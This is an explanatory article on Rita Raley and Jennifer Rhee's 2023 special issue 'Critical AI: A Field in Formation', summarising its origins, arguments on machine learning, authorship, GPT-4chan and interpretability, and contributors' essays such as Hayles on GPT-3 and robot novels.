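# Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee's "Critical AI: A Field in Formation" (2023)

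## What is the special issue, and what scholarship did it grow from?

*Critical AI: A Field in Formation* is a special issue of the journal *American Literature* about artificial intelligence (AI). The literary scholars Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee edited it, and Duke University Press published it in June 2023 as volume 95, number 2. "Critical AI", also called critical AI studies, is humanities and social research that explains how AI systems work and criticises their history, assumptions and effects.

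The 264-page issue contains the editors' introduction, four articles and thirteen review pieces. An appendix to the introduction contains six short statements from other researchers. Duke University Press, in *Critical AI* (2023), lists nineteen contributors, whose subjects include poetry, race, warfare, teaching, ecology and speculative fiction. Some of the subjects, such as military drones and digital assistants, are far from what a journal of American literature usually prints. The editors included them because software could write passable prose by 2020, and they thought this had changed reading and writing themselves.

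Raley is a professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Her main book is *Tactical Media* (2009), and UC Santa Barbara's profile *Rita Raley* lists her interests as digital media, artistic practice, language and cultural critique. Rhee is an associate professor of English at Virginia Commonwealth University. She wrote *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018), a study of how robots in technology and culture express ideas about who counts as human, and co-edited a Palgrave handbook of literature and science in 2020.

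In *Critical AI*, their introduction to the issue, Raley and Rhee (2023) trace the project to a roundtable at the January 2021 convention of the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main North American body for scholars of language and literature. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and Priscilla Wald organised it under the title "Literary Intelligence, Artificial Learning: Language, Media, and Machines". According to the convention programme for *Thursday 7 January*, Chun chaired the session and the speakers were Evan Donahue, Théo Lepage-Richer, Colin Milburn, Raley and Rhee. The session's premise was that nobody can understand how AI is changing the world without studying where computation meets language and culture. Donahue later wrote one of the issue's four articles and Milburn one of its six statements. But the editors say the issue developed independently of the roundtable and its organisers.

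Raley and Rhee say that the issue takes account of the situation before August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the issue came out seven months later. Its contributors therefore wrote before most people had used a chatbot of this kind, although their readers very likely had by the time it was published. The introduction mentions Google's PaLM, Meta's Open Pretrained Transformer and the image generator DALL-E 2, but not ChatGPT. In his statement, Milburn reports that students were already experimenting with AI for critical writing, and that average machine output was getting hard to tell from average undergraduate work. He is describing the situation before ChatGPT, though readers could mistake the passage for a reaction to it.

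### Machine learning, training data and language models

Most of what the contributors call AI is machine learning, in which engineers fit software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. The older way to make software that recognises tulips, for example, would be to write rules about petals, stems and colours. In machine learning, the programmer collects many pictures, labels each one, and runs a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's answers match the labels. Engineers call the pictures and labels the training data, the numbers the parameters, and the fitted result a model.

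The editors' introduction opens with *Myriad (Tulips)*, a 2018 installation by the artist Anna Ridler, who took thousands of photographs of tulips over three months in the Netherlands and labelled them by hand ("dead", "blooming", "some stripes"). Ridler then used the photographs as training data for a second work, *Mosaic Virus*, which generates pictures of tulips that never existed. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces images and the other classifies images as real or fake. Training pushes the first model towards producing images that the second classifies as real.

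Raley and Rhee contrast Ridler's collection with ImageNet, the large database of labelled images on which much research in machine vision has depended. Anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, helped label ImageNet's images. A visitor to the gallery can see who labelled Ridler's tulips and in what words, whereas ImageNet's labellers are out of sight, though their judgements still affect what a model produces.

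A large language model applies the same method to text, and here the label comes free, because it is simply the next word. Given "the tulips were in full", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the word that really came next and adjusts the parameters so that this word becomes more likely. Multiplying the probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

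p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training raises this number for the passages in the training data. To generate text, the software picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

The editors use two OpenAI models to show how fast this technique grew. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. To find pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI followed links from the forum Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. Reddit's users therefore helped choose GPT-2's training data, presumably without knowing it. Choices like this are a large part of what critical AI scholars study.

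GPT-2 did fairly well on tasks it had not been specially trained for. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. It could write coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model, citing fears of misuse, and released a much smaller version. It also withheld the data set and the training code. These decisions bear on the idea of the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden, or are said to be hidden by its makers or users. GPT-2 was hard to inspect partly because neural networks are complicated and partly because OpenAI had decided not to share it. Raley and Rhee point readers to an open-source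 imitation of the training data.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts its training text at 570 gigabytes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 by typing a task into it in ordinary text, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this "in-context learning", because the instructions and examples are the opening of a text that the model continues. The important change for people outside engineering, such as literary scholars, was that they could now experiment with a language model by writing to it. Brown and colleagues also found that human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from those of human writers, though the model still struggled on some other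 tests. Contributors to the special issue usually have GPT-3 in mind when they discuss what language models can do, but later systems have long since overtaken it.

### The earlier scholarship

Literary scholars were already arguing about these models before the 2021 roundtable. An MLA panel in January 2020 featured Microsoft researchers, and Wai Chee Dimock then wrote about it in an editor's column for the association's journal, *PMLA*. Lauren Goodlad of Rutgers University replied in a 2021 letter, *To the Editor*, objecting more to how AI was being discussed than to any technical point. Dimock had cited a start-up's promise that within five years AI would write screenplays that people judged better than human work. Goodlad considered it obvious that AI could deepen inequality and concentrate power, and asked who benefited from talking as though the technology's future were already settled.

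Raley and Rhee also describe older roots. The one they expect literary scholars to know best is the study of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication in machines and living things. They cite N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) and John Johnston's *The Allure of Machinic Life* (2008). The editors value these books because Hayles and Johnston made the effort to understand technical work that now looks like a precursor of machine learning, and read it together with novels and cultural theory, though neither book is about machine learning in its present form. Hayles continues this line of work in the issue itself, where Hayles (2023) considers texts by GPT-3 alongside three recent novels about conscious robots.

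Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) is a feminist critique of AI that draws on Adam's experience as a software developer in the mid-1980s, on a research project about social security law in the United Kingdom. First-wave AI systems typically ran on rules written by people, so Adam's objections do not all apply to GPT-3. Raley and Rhee take up Adam's position as a critic who had helped to build AI, and they want critics of machine learning to have some of the same practical knowledge.

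Media studies and science and technology studies (which examines how science and technology are made and how they shape society) supplied ways of writing about machine learning. Raley and Rhee consider Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017) a relatively early example. Mackenzie reads programming languages, algorithms, platforms and data sets closely, sometimes using poststructuralist theory, and asks how machine learning combines knowledge with data. Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle's collection *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021) focuses on the model itself. They describe a model as a rather inert structure of matrices and vectors (grids and lists of numbers) and are interested in how it becomes entangled with social life. Their subtitle, *An Incursion into Critical AI Studies*, shows that the field's name was in use two years before the special issue appeared. In UC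 Press' *Humanities in the Loop* (2026), Goodlad similarly credits media studies and other disciplines close to the humanities with giving critical AI studies much of its momentum.

Another group of writers began with the harm that AI systems do. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about search engines and racism. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that commercial software that classifies faces by gender was more accurate for some groups of people than for others. Research like this gave the field specific failures to explain. The editors list several, including a hiring platform that filtered out women's résumés and a facial recognition system that wrongly labelled a Black teenager as a criminal. Chun's *Discriminating Data* (2021) connects correlation, the statistical idea behind much pattern-finding in data, with the history of eugenics.

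Research on labour and infrastructure widened the subject from what models do to what it takes to make them. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) is about the low-paid online work behind supposedly automatic systems, the kind that went into ImageNet. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) also covers mining, energy and environmental damage. A doctoral student who reviewed the book for HASTAC, an academic network for the humanities, arts and technology, enjoyed its harsh view of the industry but wanted more guidance towards alternatives.

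"Critical making," a term from the digital humanities, software studies and related fields, means building or taking apart a technology as a way of thinking about it critically. Raley and Rhee say that critical AI has partly taken over this role, and they compare it with earlier hands-on work by scholars and artists on biotechnology and nanotechnology. One of their examples is Stephanie Dinkins's *Not the Only One*, a sculpture that holds conversations. Dinkins trained it on a small set of oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece, whereas OpenAI had gathered millions of web pages from strangers. The project is too small to replace GPT-3, but it shows that scraping the internet is one choice among others and that the people whose words go into a model can keep control of them.

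### Centres and journals

The editors connect the field's recent growth with the "Zoom era", when language models were improving quickly and online meetings helped scattered researchers form an international community. They also point to institutions, including the AI Now Institute at New York University, the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University (where Chun works), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and a University of California working group on "critical machine learning studies". *Critical Inquiry*, *Daedalus* and other journals had published special issues or groups of essays on the subject.

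This is good evidence that people and money were gathering around AI in the humanities, but weaker evidence that the groups had a method in common. The editors also belonged to the circle they were describing. On a UC Santa Barbara department page, Raley calls the special issue a "collaborative field articulation", which suggests that the contributors were helping to define the field as well as reporting on it. The list also included the journal *Critical AI*, which the editors described as forthcoming. It has since begun publication, and its editor in chief and cofounder is Goodlad, according to its Duke University Press page.

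## What do Raley and Rhee mean by critical AI, and what do they ask scholars to do?

Raley and Rhee come closest to defining critical AI near the end of their introduction, where they describe a field that combines explanation with critique and tends towards practical work with machine learning. They lead up to this description with examples, starting with Anna Ridler's *Myriad (Tulips)*.

In *Myriad (Tulips)*, a note on the installation, Ridler says there are ten thousand photographs. Labelling them by hand was difficult because she had to decide whether a tulip was white or pale pink, and whether it was a bud or had just started to bloom, knowing that someone else might have decided differently. She also chose the photographs with the results in mind, since the generated tulips would lose their oddities if there were too many, and the model would keep repeating one or two pictures if there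 were too few.

The editors think the installation shows the human work that comes before any picture appears on a screen. They stress that Ridler exhibited the training data as an artwork with its own title, although *Mosaic Virus*, which depends on it, is technically more complex. (The Victoria and Albert Museum now holds six hundred of the photographs, according to *Selected photographs from 'Myriad (Tulips)'*, its catalogue entry for Ridler's gift.) The editors see exhibiting the data as a step towards opening the black box. But a visitor can inspect only what went into the model, not how the model turns photographs of real flowers into pictures of imaginary ones.

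By Ridler's count, ImageNet has only about 1,000 tulips among its fourteen million images. Raley and Rhee accept that ImageNet, and the later investment in large labelled data sets, helped make the past decade's progress possible. They value Ridler's collection as another way of looking at the same process, and don't suggest that artists' collections could replace ImageNet.

Raley and Rhee also welcome the history in Ridler's work because they think most talk about AI considers only the present. *Mosaic Virus* is named after the disease that striped tulip petals and raised the flowers' price during the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip mania. Ridler explains in *Mosaic Virus 2019* that the generated petals become more striped as the price of bitcoin rises and turn a single colour as it falls. She compares the tulip and bitcoin bubbles with the booms and collapses in AI funding.

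Their other main example is Stephanie Dinkins's talking sculpture *Not The Only One*, which she describes as the memoir of one Black American family, told in the first person by an AI character. The editors present it as a model of "data sovereignty", the principle that people should be able to understand, and even control, how others collect and use data about them. They contrast it with WebText, OpenAI's training data for GPT-2, which they regard as fencing off a language that belongs to everyone.

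But the family's words were not enough to make the sculpture talk. Interviewed for Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her* in March 2026, Dinkins recalled looking for a larger body of text to use as a base for the oral histories. Much of what was available seemed violent to her. In film dialogue, for instance, Black characters were mostly servants or supportive friends. She assembled 40,000 lines of her own instead, which is still very little, and the sculpture sometimes answers in non sequiturs. Dinkins prefers that to resting her family's history on "historic cruelty". Her account complicates the editors' example because it suggests that keeping control over the data made the sculpture considerably less fluent.

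### What "AI" refers to

Raley and Rhee think "artificial intelligence" is a misleading term. They quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argues that it "falsely implies something singular and unprecedented". They also mention a popular internet joke in which an audience ignores statistics presented as machine learning, then flocks to the same statistics when they are presented as AI. They think William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) added to the confusion by helping readers to think of AI as a single, unimaginable thing. It ends with a newly merged AI too vast for its creator to imagine or for Gibson to describe. They contrast the novel with the Korean television drama *Start-Up* (2020), whose first episode shows an image-recognition algorithm at work on a screen.

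Raley and Rhee still use the word "AI", out of what they call "linguistic pragmatism". They treat it as a metonym, as people use "Hollywood" to mean the film industry. They propose to study AI as an assemblage of technologies and sociotechnical practices, and as a concept, an ideology and a *dispositif*. They do not explain these terms, but a system that ranks job applicants can illustrate them.

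As an assemblage, the system includes the model, the old applications used to train it, the servers, the recruiters and the company's rules. The concept is that choosing an employee is a kind of calculation, so a machine could do it. The ideology might be the belief that a computer's ranking is more objective than a manager's. *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's term for a network of institutions, techniques and ideas through which power works. Here it would include employment law, personnel departments and the habit of writing résumés to suit software, all of which affect who gets work and how people present themselves.

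This broad definition lets critics study a system from its code to its effects within one field. It also risks turning critical AI into the study of computers and society in general. Raley and Rhee recognize this risk but answer that the field has a more precise focus on data, algorithms, model architectures and prediction.

### Thinking from within

In their introduction, Raley and Rhee mainly ask scholars to "think from within" the techniques and tools of machine learning, and to use what they learn to develop new critical methods. The editors want scholars to have some first-hand expertise, but this could come from archives or fieldwork as well as from practice, so not everyone has to build models. They divide what critics need to know into three "literacies".

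Technical literacy means being able to navigate function calls, Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text with runnable code) and GitHub repositories (online folders where programmers share software). GPT-2's published code, for example, keeps the model's mathematics in one file and uses short separate files to take in a prompt and print the reply. Other programmers wrote their own versions of these short files and, with some further training of the model, turned GPT-2 into a text adventure game and a dictionary of made-up words. A critic who knows this can ask whether an objectionable sentence came from the model or from the software around it.

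Sociocultural literacy is for analysing how AI relates to new forms of capital and to what the editors call a global technomanagerial class. Historical literacy covers the precursors of machine learning, from probability and cybernetics to computer graphics and gaming.

Few scholars could master all of this alone. The editors say that critical AI works across disciplines, so a group might manage it, but they do not say how much technical knowledge is enough. They also want scholars to explain machine learning to a wider public through diagrams and plainer writing, though their own introduction is not a good example of such writing.

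### Correlation and discrimination

One of the field's main themes is "correlationism", which here means treating correlations found in data as sufficient grounds for knowledge or decisions. Suppose a company fits a model to ten years of its own hiring decisions. If its managers mostly hired men, words that are more common on women's résumés will correlate with rejection, and the model will give those résumés lower scores even though nobody wrote a rule about sex. The low scores may accurately predict what the managers would have done, but it is a mistake to treat them as knowledge of who would do the job well.

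Raley and Rhee connect this habit of thought with Wendy Chun's history of correlation and eugenics, and with work by Orit Halpern and colleagues that traces it from data science into conspiracy theory. Their list of failures includes the hiring platform that filtered out women's résumés, a Tesla that mistook the side of a truck for the sky, and an image recognition system that classified a turtle as a rifle. They discuss these only briefly, but the remedies are likely to differ. More varied images might have helped the car, but more records from the same managers would only train a hiring model to reproduce their preferences more exactly.

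The editors admit that their own introduction, with its dense lists of names and titles, also has "correlationist overtones", and they hope that critical AI will become a "macrotheory" that organizes the material. The admission is fair, since they often place works side by side and leave readers to infer how the works are related.

### Authorship and GPT-4chan

Raley and Rhee's boldest argument is that text produced with GPT-3 has no proper author, or has one only because somebody claims it afterwards. Each sentence depends on the people who wrote the training data, the engineers who built the model and the user who typed the prompt. Raley and Rhee argue that these contributions are now so entangled that nobody can really determine whose words these are or, by extension, who is responsible for them. They take this, rather than whether machines can fool people, as the lesson of the Turing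 test, in which a judge tries to tell from written conversation whether the other party is a machine.

Their example is GPT-4chan, which the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made in 2022 by further training the language model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts. Kilcher's ten bots then wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of the board's posts in that time. Some users suspected a government agent or a team. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots. This fits the editors' argument because readers of the board could no longer tell who or what had written a post.

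Responsibility was easier to assign than Raley and Rhee suggest, because Kilcher had chosen the data and released the bots without telling the board's users. According to The Gradient (2022), hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, first restricted access to it and then cut it off. Kilcher and The Gradient's writer agreed that he had deployed the model but disagreed about the harm. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown a concrete instance of it, while the writer argued that a ready-made model obviously made it easier to build hateful bots.

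The editors' claim is more convincing when applied to what happened next. People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, points out that anyone with a little technical knowledge could use it to produce more of the same language. If such a post turned up on another forum a year later, it might be impossible to trace. But a lack of evidence about who was responsible would not mean that nobody was.

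The episode also gives some support to the demand for technical literacy. Kilcher announced that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 because it scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The Gradient's writer examined the test and found that all the models in question did worse than random guessing on its multiple-choice version, because they had picked up the misconceptions from their training data. GPT-4chan most likely scored higher because it had forgotten some of these misconceptions and was answering more randomly.

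### Five lines of inquiry

Raley and Rhee close with five lines of inquiry for scholars in the humanities. One is history, where they ask where AI came from and refuse to discuss it only in terms of the present and an "irrationally exuberant future". Ridler's note contains a good example. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a set of iris measurements in 1936 that still comes with Scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning package. Fisher was also heavily involved in eugenics. That does not make his statistics racist, and a historian would have to show what, if anything, carried over from his eugenics to them.

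Their second subject is what happens to people, and to the idea of the human, when software sorts individuals and guides their choices. They think recommendation systems make this question urgent. A video service, for example, treats each viewer as a pattern of past choices, and its suggestions may then make the viewer fit that pattern more closely. The subject also includes older questions about who counts as human and whether only humans think.

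One question in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is how classification and calculation affect what counts as knowing something. The editors borrow Kate Crawford's description of AI as imposing a "Linnaean order of machine-readable tables" on the world, after the eighteenth-century botanist Carl Linnaeus. Ridler points out that Linnaeus left colour out of his system because he realised how subjective it was, whereas her own labels include it.

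The fourth line of research, rhetoric and aesthetics, covers how stories, images and artworks shape public opinion about AI. The editors resist giving novels and films a privileged place in the field, which is notable in a literature journal. They still want scholars to interpret such works, particularly those that use machine learning to reflect on it.

The last line of inquiry is interpretability and explainability, or how far people can find out why a model produced a given output. Raley and Rhee recall a scene from a documentary about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which one of the program's moves against the champion Lee Sedol baffles its developers. They call this "performative wonder" and think it feeds the myth of an impenetrable black box. They then cite an acclaimed schoolteacher who lost a job because of a machine-learning system's unexplained decision, which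 shows why people need explanations. The black box is a myth in the first example and a real injustice in the second, which is consistent if the myth is that nobody could ever find out why a model produced its output.

### Interpreting a poem and interpreting a neural network

Raley and Rhee ask literary scholars to help bring interpretation in machine learning into line with hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpreting texts. But "interpretation" might mean different things in the two fields. Even its technical meaning is unsettled. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, put clarifying the notion first among four tasks for philosophers.

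An engineer usually wants to know what caused an output, and can experiment to find out. If removing the name of a women's college from a résumé raises its score, the name probably contributed to the lower score. A critic can also swap a word in a poem to see what the original contributes, but the evidence is how readers respond, and readers differ. Critics often welcome these differences. *Interpretable Outputs*, a 2021 article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, describes humanists' long-standing interest in nuance, uncertainty and ambiguity, which computational methods can make inaccessible but can also help to discover. A critic may find two conflicting readings of a poem worth keeping, while an engineer with two conflicting explanations for the same rejected application would want to rule one out.

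The two activities become more alike when engineers have to put what they find into words. Suppose one part of a network becomes active for most of Ridler's photographs. It might be responding to tulips, petals or smooth curved edges, and all three descriptions could fit the examples. To choose among them, engineers have to go back and forth between the part and the whole, as a reader does between a line and its poem. There may be no good human word for the feature. In UC Santa Barbara's *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Fabian Offert, who later contributed to the special issue, suggested that neural networks' perspectives might be "fundamentally irreconcilable with our own", and considered this a reason for humanities scholars to study them.

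So the two kinds of interpretation have more in common than the name, mainly that both involve description. Literary training does not replace experiments for finding causes. Even a correct causal explanation would not be enough for the schoolteacher, who also needs to know whether what the system measured is a fair test of good teaching.

### Harm and governance

The dangers Raley and Rhee discuss already existed when they wrote. Besides biased decisions and hate speech, they point to research on exploited labour, extractive industries and the shaping of people's behaviour. In a note, they say that criticism of the environmental impact of large language models, especially from their long training, can temper excitement about the models. In the same note, they mention encoded bias and the "downstream effects" of foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt for their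 own products. Those products can inherit the models' flaws.

Raley and Rhee say little about governance. They want data sets, models and applications to be fair, transparent and accountable, and they think artists are well placed to test systems and show the public their limits. They cite research on law and regulation but do not back any particular law, regulator or form of audit. Their most specific proposal is community control of data, which works best on a small scale. Dinkins could ask her aunt and her niece, but it is much less clear whom OpenAI should have asked about millions of web pages. The users of /pol/ are also a community, and giving them control over their posts would not make a model trained on those posts any less hateful.

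Raley and Rhee do not discuss the risk that AI could cause human extinction, or alignment, the problem of making models follow human intentions. Their introduction presents the single all-powerful AI only as a cultural image, with *Neuromancer* as the main example. They are interested in how that image has affected the public's idea of AI, and do not address whether anyone could build such a system.

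## What did the contributors argue, and where do they disagree?

All four articles in the special issue are about computer-generated text, and Raley and Rhee group them by their interest in narrative and poetics. Avery Slater studies the institutions behind early computer poetry, and Michele Elam asks how language models affect literary history. Hayles (2023), in *Subversion of the Human Aura*, asks how critics should read machine-written text. Evan Donahue draws on the history and practice of AI and focuses on communication between people and machines, according to Duke University's *Evan Donahue*. The title of Donahue's dissertation, "Android Linguistics: How Machines Do Things With Words", plays on J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*, a book about utterances, such as promises, that are also actions.

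### Computer poetry and its sponsors

Slater covers the period from the end of the Second World War to the rise of the personal computer, when computers were large and expensive and poets usually needed a university laboratory, a defence contractor or a corporation to use one. A simple poetry program fills the gaps in a sentence pattern with words picked at random from lists, prints the line and begins again. Slater discusses poems by Alison Knowles, Nanni Balestrini and others alongside the scientific interests of the mathematician Theo Lutz and the linguist Margaret Masterman, because research on machine translation and early AI influenced how people made poetry with computers.

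Slater argues that these poems often helped to persuade the public of the computer's power and prestige. He calls this outlook "post-automation poetics" and follows it up to GPT-3. The comparison with GPT models works well for publicity, since OpenAI also introduced GPT-2 with samples of its prose, but less well for authorship. Someone who writes a program around word lists has chosen every word it can print, while someone who prompts GPT-3 has chosen almost none of the words it produces.

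### Elam on poetry and optimisation

Elam, a professor of humanities at Stanford, called her article "Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?" To optimise something is to adjust it until a measured quantity is as high or as low as possible, and training a language model does this by raising the probability of the next word. Unsigned study notes on the article, published on Knowt, give poetry that GPT-3 generated from Maya Angelou's work as an example of what concerns her. According to the notes, the model blends distinct vernaculars and turns history into aggregated data. The refrain of Angelou's "Still I Rise" responds to a history of slavery that the poem names. A model could reproduce the repetition and the defiant tone without connecting them to that history.

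This is a fair criticism of an imitation, but one bad poem does not prove that language models can't do better. A longer prompt or a later model might supply the missing history. Elam's objection to optimisation is harder to answer with a better model, because it concerns what people want from literature. According to Knowt's notes, she values depth over speed and reflection over productivity, and does not want reading to be frictionless. In a related essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Elam describes artists of colour who challenge "frictionlessness" as a commercial goal and present race and gender as changing social processes instead of data points. Dinkins's talking sculpture, with its non sequiturs, seems a good example of art that keeps some friction. Elam does not rule out writing with AI, which the notes also describe as an interlocutor that can show writers their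 own clichés.

### Hayles and the null strategy

Hayles starts from Walter Benjamin, who argued in the 1930s that mechanical reproduction destroys an artwork's "aura", which comes from its place in a tradition. She thinks software that can simulate voices, faces and writing now threatens a similar aura around people, including the belief that each person is unique. She thinks some of the consequences could be liberating but many will not be.

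One of Hayles's examples is *Pharmako-AI* (2020), which K Allado-McDowell says they wrote with GPT-3. In an introduction to the book, Irenosen Okojie finds deep wisdom in it, including the parts GPT-3 generated. Hayles jokes that this turns AI into an "artificial guru". She calls this way of reading the "null strategy", after the null hypothesis in statistics, under which a difference between two groups is random noise. Readers who use this strategy assume that any differences between human and machine texts are irrelevant.

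Literary theory offers some support for this. Roland Barthes, in "The Death of the Author", concentrated on the codes in a text instead of its author, and Michel Foucault, following Samuel Beckett, asked what it matters who is speaking. Critics who have spent decades telling students to ignore the author may find it awkward to argue that authorship matters when the author is a machine.

Hayles brings the author back anyway, arguing that GPT-3 has a model of language but no model of the world. The program turns words, or pieces of words, into vectors and uses them to calculate next-word probabilities, so it has learned only how words go with other words. A child learns "hot" along with the experience of hot things, and Hayles thinks such experience allows language to refer to anything. Without it, GPT-3 will inevitably produce sentences that fit together as language but don't match how things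 work. She calls this "fragility of reference". GPT-2's fires burning under water are an example. Both terms come from a companion article by Hayles (2022), *Inside the Mind of an AI*.

Hayles thinks GPT-3's texts could enrich the literary canon as "cracked mirrors" of human language, and she does not want critics to dismiss them. But in her view critics need to know that a machine produced them, and ideally what the prompt was, because the output is very sensitive to it. This is hard to reconcile with the editors' argument that nobody can really determine whose words these are. Critics may be unable to apply Hayles's method to an unlabeled text. She could reply that a critic only has to know that GPT-3 was involved, not who wrote each phrase, and that is enough for a book like *Pharmako-AI*.

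(One of her notes also says, wrongly, that Google had taken over OpenAI. It is a small error, but an unfortunate one in a field that cares about who owns AI.)

### Does a language model have a model of the world?

Hayles's claim combines three ideas: GPT-3 learned only from text, it represents only relations between words, and it has no body. The point about training data was true of GPT-3, but developers have since trained many models on images and sound as well. Such a model can connect the word "tulip" with photographs of tulips, so its use of the word depends on more than other words. But training on photographs doesn't involve smelling or touching a real tulip.

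A model trained only on text, or on something like it, may still represent more than text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Then they trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. The probe was nearly always right. Finding this information does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to correspond to a different position. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the new position.

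In this small world, then, learning to predict the "language" involved learning something about what it described. Othello is an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board. But English sentences leave out most of what is happening around their writers, and some are false.

A 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues gives Hayles more support. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict where the planets would go next. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it failed to apply Newton's law of gravitation. The model had apparently learned to make good predictions without a coherent understanding of the physics. Although this experiment used orbits rather than text, a language model could take similar shortcuts, and its prose might look sound until somebody asked an unusual question.

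Convincing output is weaker evidence than either experiment. In older text adventures, programmers fixed the world in advance and the player had to solve it. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of world models, this changed when language models began to create the world, as in *AI Dungeon*, which generates new branches of the story in response to whatever the player types. If a player leaves a lamp in the cellar and finds it there an hour later, the model may have kept track of the lamp, or it may just be using the earlier sentence, which is still in its input.

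Literary scholars have also begun to question the division between language and world. *AI University in Ruins*, an essay in *PMLA*, attributes major breakthroughs in AI to finding patterns in vast amounts of text, and notes that researchers now debate how much of the world words contain. That question seems better than Hayles's choice between a model of language and a model of the world, because a language model can represent some parts of the world well, others badly and others not at all.

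Her point about bodies still holds, since nothing a probe finds in GPT-3 changes the fact that it never had a childhood. But lacking a body does not by itself explain factual mistakes, because people write accurately about the inside of the sun, which nobody has touched. "Fragility of reference" is still a good name for a certain kind of error, but critics should not expect to find that error in every machine text, or only in machine texts.

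### *Klara and the Sun*

Hayles doubts that anyone will ever make a conscious robot, though she does not rule it out. Such a robot would need a model of the world or a way of building one. She turns to novels about conscious robots because novelists can either ignore the differences between robots and people or try to learn something from them, and GPT-3's readers have a similar choice.

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is an "Artificial Friend" whom a mother buys as a companion for her daughter Josie. Josie is seriously ill after a procedure to make her more intelligent, and her sister has already died from it. When Klara has trouble taking in a scene, she sees it divided into boxes. On a trip to a waterfall, she sees the mother's face fill eight boxes, and the eyes laugh cruelly in one and look sad in the next. Hayles points out that a real vision system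 would use boxes to pick out the features of objects, whereas Ishiguro uses them to show what Klara feels.

Klara later discovers why the mother has been so interested in her ability to imitate Josie. The "portrait" Josie has been sitting for is an empty robot body, and if Josie dies, Klara is supposed to move into it and "continue" her. For Hayles, the word "portrait" links the aura of an artwork to the aura of a person, so Benjamin's question about what happens to a painting when people can copy it also applies to a child. Josie's father hates the portrait's maker because he suspects the man may be right that science can "excavate, copy, transfer" everything in his daughter.

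Josie recovers, so nobody has to find out. Klara ends up in a junkyard, where she goes over her memories as she loses the ability to move. Hayles accepts that Ishiguro may want readers to be angry about this, but complains that he never confronts what rights a conscious robot might have. She prefers Ian McEwan's *Machines like Me* (2019), in which a man uses a hammer to kill the robot he bought, and a fictional Alan Turing tells him that he tried to destroy a life.

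This seems a little hard on Ishiguro. Klara never questions her position, and a reader may notice the injustice more because she doesn't point it out. Hayles could have made a better case against the boxes. She wants fiction to explore how a machine's mind differs from a human one, and seeing a face broken up by its mixed emotions is quite human. Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017) meets her standard more fully. Its military robot, Paladin, analyses stress in people's voices and communicates silently with sprinkler systems. Paladin also trusts certain people because of programs in a part of its mind that it cannot inspect.

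Hayles ends by proposing that we extend the human aura to animals and to conscious robots, if they ever exist, and respect cognition wherever it occurs, including in "computational media". Her 2025 book *Bacteria to AI* develops this into a framework that covers how living things, from bacteria to humans, and some forms of AI make meaning. She therefore came to put more weight on what machines can do with meaning than her remarks about GPT-3 might suggest. The two positions are compatible, since a system could make some kind of meaning without experiencing the world as a human does, but they make it harder to draw a sharp line between language and everything else.

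### The review pieces

The thirteen review pieces cover a much wider range of topics than the articles. Lindsay Thomas writes on robotics, J. D. Schnepf on drones and other military technology, Christopher Grobe on digital assistants and Patrick Jagoda on AI and video games. Tung-Hui Hu reviews AI art, and Sherryl Vint reviews recent portrayals of AI. R. Joshua Scannell writes on race and Melody Jue on ecologies. Tyler Shoemaker reviews Roberge and Castelle's collection, while Seb Franklin reads Chun's *Discriminating Data* and Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* for what they contribute to an understanding of dispossession. The other three are by Fabian Offert, Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal and Luke Stark.

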